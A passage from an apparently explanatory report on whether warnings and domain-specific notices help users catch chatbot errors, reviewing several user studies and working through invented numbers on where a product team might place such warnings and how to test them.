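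None of the studies lasted long enough to show whether warnings lose their effect over time. Half of the participants in the LSAT experiment finished in under ten minutes, after seeing four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues raise the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded, and expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users.

### Notices where a model often fails

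Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people more specific notices. They recruited 225 online workers, each of whom did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third of the workers did their task alone. The others saw answers from a simulated AI and read that it was 90% accurate overall. Half of these also saw a notice whenever an item was of a type the AI did badly on.

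Each participant classified 30 items. The AI classified 19 of the 20 ordinary items correctly, but only two of the five items of one weak type and one of the five of another. In the review task, for example, the weak types were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A notice might state that the AI was 20% accurate on such items, or that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

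Participants with both the AI and the notices were more accurate at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds than people working alone, but they were not reliably more accurate on either task than people who had the AI without notices. The satellite images were easy enough that people working alone got about 90% right.

The notices clearly helped people correct errors in only one of the six weak types, pictures of two similar woodpeckers. People could tell the woodpeckers apart when working alone, but followed the AI's wrong answers without a notice. Blanchard and colleagues say the notices improved error verification and appropriate reliance across all three domains, which is more than the results support.

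The notices in the review task failed even though they gave participants enough information to correct most errors. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right on only 20% of a certain type, anyone who always chose the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. Participants evidently didn't do this, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that they didn't know whether to overrule the AI. A better notice might have read, "For reviews like this, the opposite answer is usually right." A chatbot's questions rarely have only two possible answers, so its notice should instead show users where to look, for example by linking to the government's current table when they ask about benefit rates.

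Cabrera and colleagues also report that participants relied more on the AI for items without a notice, but the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. On the ordinary reviews, people with the AI alone scored about 14 percentage points higher than people without it, and people with the AI and notices scored about 21 points higher, but the paper reports no reliable difference between the two groups with the AI. On the ordinary satellite images, those two groups differed by only about one point.

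If the effect is real, it was useful in this experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the items without a notice. But it also means that users may take the absence of a notice as a guarantee that the answer is right. Each participant saw only one wrong answer without a notice, and the paper gives no separate detection rate for those answers, so it can't show whether the notices on other items made people miss more of them.

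### Teaching users the pattern in advance

A company could teach users where its model fails instead of showing a notice beside each answer. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and multiple-choice exam questions, but the teaching didn't make people more accurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

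They first asked whether the model's errors formed groups worth teaching. For any group of questions, such as those on one subject, they calculated

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

A group with low coverage contains too few of the errors to be worth a warning, and warnings about a group with a low error ratio would mostly be false alarms. The researchers looked for an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least a third of the answers are wrong. On a set of school maths problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, with 11.2% of its errors, so a warning for that group would miss almost nine errors in ten. As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder to cover with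 a few warnings, and a warning written for an older model may name the wrong subject.

They then tested whether software could find and describe the groups. The best of four methods showed a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common. Its descriptions usually came close to the known patterns. On a five-point scale, the method Mozannar and colleagues had used never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions that scored about 3 often left out something important, so the earlier participants may have learned poor descriptions.

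The researchers also questioned whether accuracy was the right measure of success, because people who rightly decide not to use the model may be unable to answer the question themselves, like Steyvers and colleagues' participants. They instead had 20 people decide whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then repeated the questions. Afterward, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting where the model would fail.

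No comparison group saw the questions twice without the teaching, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. Teaching made predictions worse in four subjects. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people had apparently applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. An automatic notice would spare users that judgment, but the software would then have to identify which questions the notice fits.

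The participants were computer science doctoral students and their friends, because crowdworkers in a pilot had misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly. Ordinary users may find such lessons harder to apply. The descriptions came from Mozannar and colleagues' work on GPT-3.5, so nobody should teach them to users of a current model.

### Whether the subject changes how people react

In a review published in June 2026, Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the content category within one design. A study that uses only medical questions can show whether a warning changes what people do with medical answers, but not whether they are more careful because the subject is medicine or whether the same warning would work differently for answers about train times.

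Some experiments come close to comparing general warnings with warnings for particular domains. Cabrera and colleagues compared how the same people handled flagged and unflagged items, but the flagged types were narrow categories within a single task, such as short hotel reviews. Stringham and colleagues covered subjects from anatomy to marketing, but asked participants to predict failures, not to decide whether to accept an answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images in a trial that included both lower-risk and higher-risk health scenarios (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, *npj Digital Medicine*). They analysed responses from 592 Australian adults without a university education. The main outcome was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT a question, not whether they doubted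 its answer.

Chatbots already give many domain-specific warnings. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. The models recommended consulting a professional in 85% of answers, and in 95% when the person asking was a patient or caregiver. Only 11% of answers stated that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a professional can't help patients tell which answers are wrong when it appears in 95% of them, though it may still lead patients to someone who can. The study didn't test how people responded to the warnings.

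### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot gives 500 answers about travel and 500 about benefit rates. It gets 25 of the travel answers (5%) and 125 of the benefit answers (25%) wrong. Without a warning, users reject 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones in both subjects. In a subject with a warning, they reject 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones.

| Where the warning appears | Extra errors stopped | Extra right answers lost | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
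|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Benefits only | 25 | about 38 | 57% | 14% | 1.2 |
| Both subjects | 30 | 85 | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |

Adding the warning to travel answers stops only five more errors and loses about 48 more right answers. The benefits-only warning gives users a higher d′ across the 1,000 answers, although it barely improves their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within either subject. It helps because it makes users warier of benefits answers, where errors are more common. In this example, it appears on 83% of wrong answers and 44% of right ones, whereas a general warning appears on every answer.

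The benefits group also shows why a team shouldn't adopt Stringham and colleagues' threshold uncritically. The group's error ratio is 125/375, or 0.33, which would fail their test, but it contains five sixths of the chatbot's errors.

Counting answers treats a missed error as no worse than a rejected right answer. Let $k$ be the harm of accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. If $p$ is the share of answers in a subject that are wrong, and a warning makes users reject an extra share $\Delta_w$ of wrong answers and $\Delta_r$ of right ones, it does more good than harm when

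$$k > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_w}$$

The threshold is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for benefits and 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 for travel. The table gives each policy's net benefit, measured in units of the harm of losing one right answer.

| Harm of a missed error ($k$) | No warning | Benefits only | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | −12.5 | −55 |
| 5 | 0 | **87.5** | 65 |
| 20 | 0 | 462.5 | **515** |

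If a missed error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a rejected correct answer, the company should show no warning. Between 1.5 and 9.5 times, it should warn only about benefits, and above 9.5 times it should warn about both.

The harm from a missed error can also differ between subjects, which may reverse the choice of where to warn. Suppose the subject with 5% errors is drug doses, where a missed error does 20 units of harm, and the subject with 25% errors is film trivia, where it does one. Over 100 answers, a warning about drug doses prevents 5 × 20 = 100 units of harm and causes 47.5 by leading users to reject correct answers. A warning about films prevents 25 units and causes 37.5. The warning is then worthwhile only for drug doses, the subject with fewer errors. But if rejecting a correct dose does three units of harm instead of one, the warning about doses causes 142.5 units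 and is no longer worthwhile.

The conclusion depends heavily on the warning's effects, which differ widely across the available studies. If a warning has no effect, as may have been true for Kıyak and colleagues' students, it doesn't matter where a company shows it. If it leads people to reject more wrong advice but no more right advice, as the reminder appeared to on the LSAT questions, the company should show it everywhere. With the strict measure for the jars, the warning would raise rejection of wrong advice by 11 points and of right advice by 8 points, which puts the thresholds at about 2 for benefits and 14 for travel.

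### What a product team should test

The team needs an error rate for each subject before it can decide where to warn. If specialists check 100 ordinary answers in each of two subjects, that is usually enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 25% one. Telling 5% from 10% takes more than 400 answers in each subject. The team should also check how well its software sorts questions into subjects. If the software puts the warning on only 80% of the benefit answers in the example, and on 10% of the travel answers by mistake, the warning stops about 20 errors instead of 25.

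The user test can then randomly assign people to see no warning, a general warning, a warning about the weak subject, or the same warning about a subject where the model does well. The last group shows whether people react to any warning, whatever its subject. As in a test of hedges, everyone should see right and wrong answers at realistic rates, but here the answers should come from both subjects. Varying the subject within the test would also begin to fill the gap that Blanchard and colleagues found. The wording should stay as similar as possible across groups so that the effect of a blunter warning isn't mistaken for an effect of its subject.

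In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, accuracy with notices rose over the 30 items on reviews and birds, so there was no sign of habituation within about 15 minutes. To check for habituation over a longer period, a product team can run its test for a month and compare the warning's effect in the first and last weeks. It should also recruit new users in the last week. If the warning still works for them but not for people who have seen it every day, habituation is the likely cause. If it works for neither group, the model or the questions may have changed.

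A domain-specific warning should lose its effect more slowly if users see it less often and find it justified more often. In the example, one in four benefit answers with the domain-specific warning is wrong, compared with about one in seven answers when the warning covers both subjects. But someone who asks only about benefits will see the domain-specific warning every time. The team should therefore compare people by how many warnings they have seen, as well as by how long they have used the product.

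To find out whether users treat answers without a warning as safe, the team should pick a subject that the domain-specific warning doesn't cover, such as travel, and compare how often users reject travel answers in the group with that warning and in a group with no warnings at all. If users do treat unwarned answers as safe, the first group will reject fewer travel answers, both right and wrong. Suppose there are 25 wrong travel answers and 475 right ones, and rejection falls from 40% to 30% for the wrong answers and from 10% to 5% for the right ones. Users will then accept 2.5 more wrong answers and about 24 more right ones, which is a net benefit unless accepting a wrong answer does more than 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

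The same reaction becomes dangerous if the error rate rises without anyone noticing. If an update makes 20% of travel answers wrong, the lack of a travel warning leads users to accept 10 more errors and only 20 more right answers. This does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of users who catch a wrong travel answer takes about 350 people per group if each judges one such answer. A test that covered only the subject with the warning would not detect the fall.

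As with hedges, the team should ask users what they think the notice means and what its absence means. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may take repeated disclaimers as a sign of honesty, which could make them trust the answers more. If that happens, users who see the general warning will reject fewer wrong answers than users who don't, and the warning will harm even people who read it.
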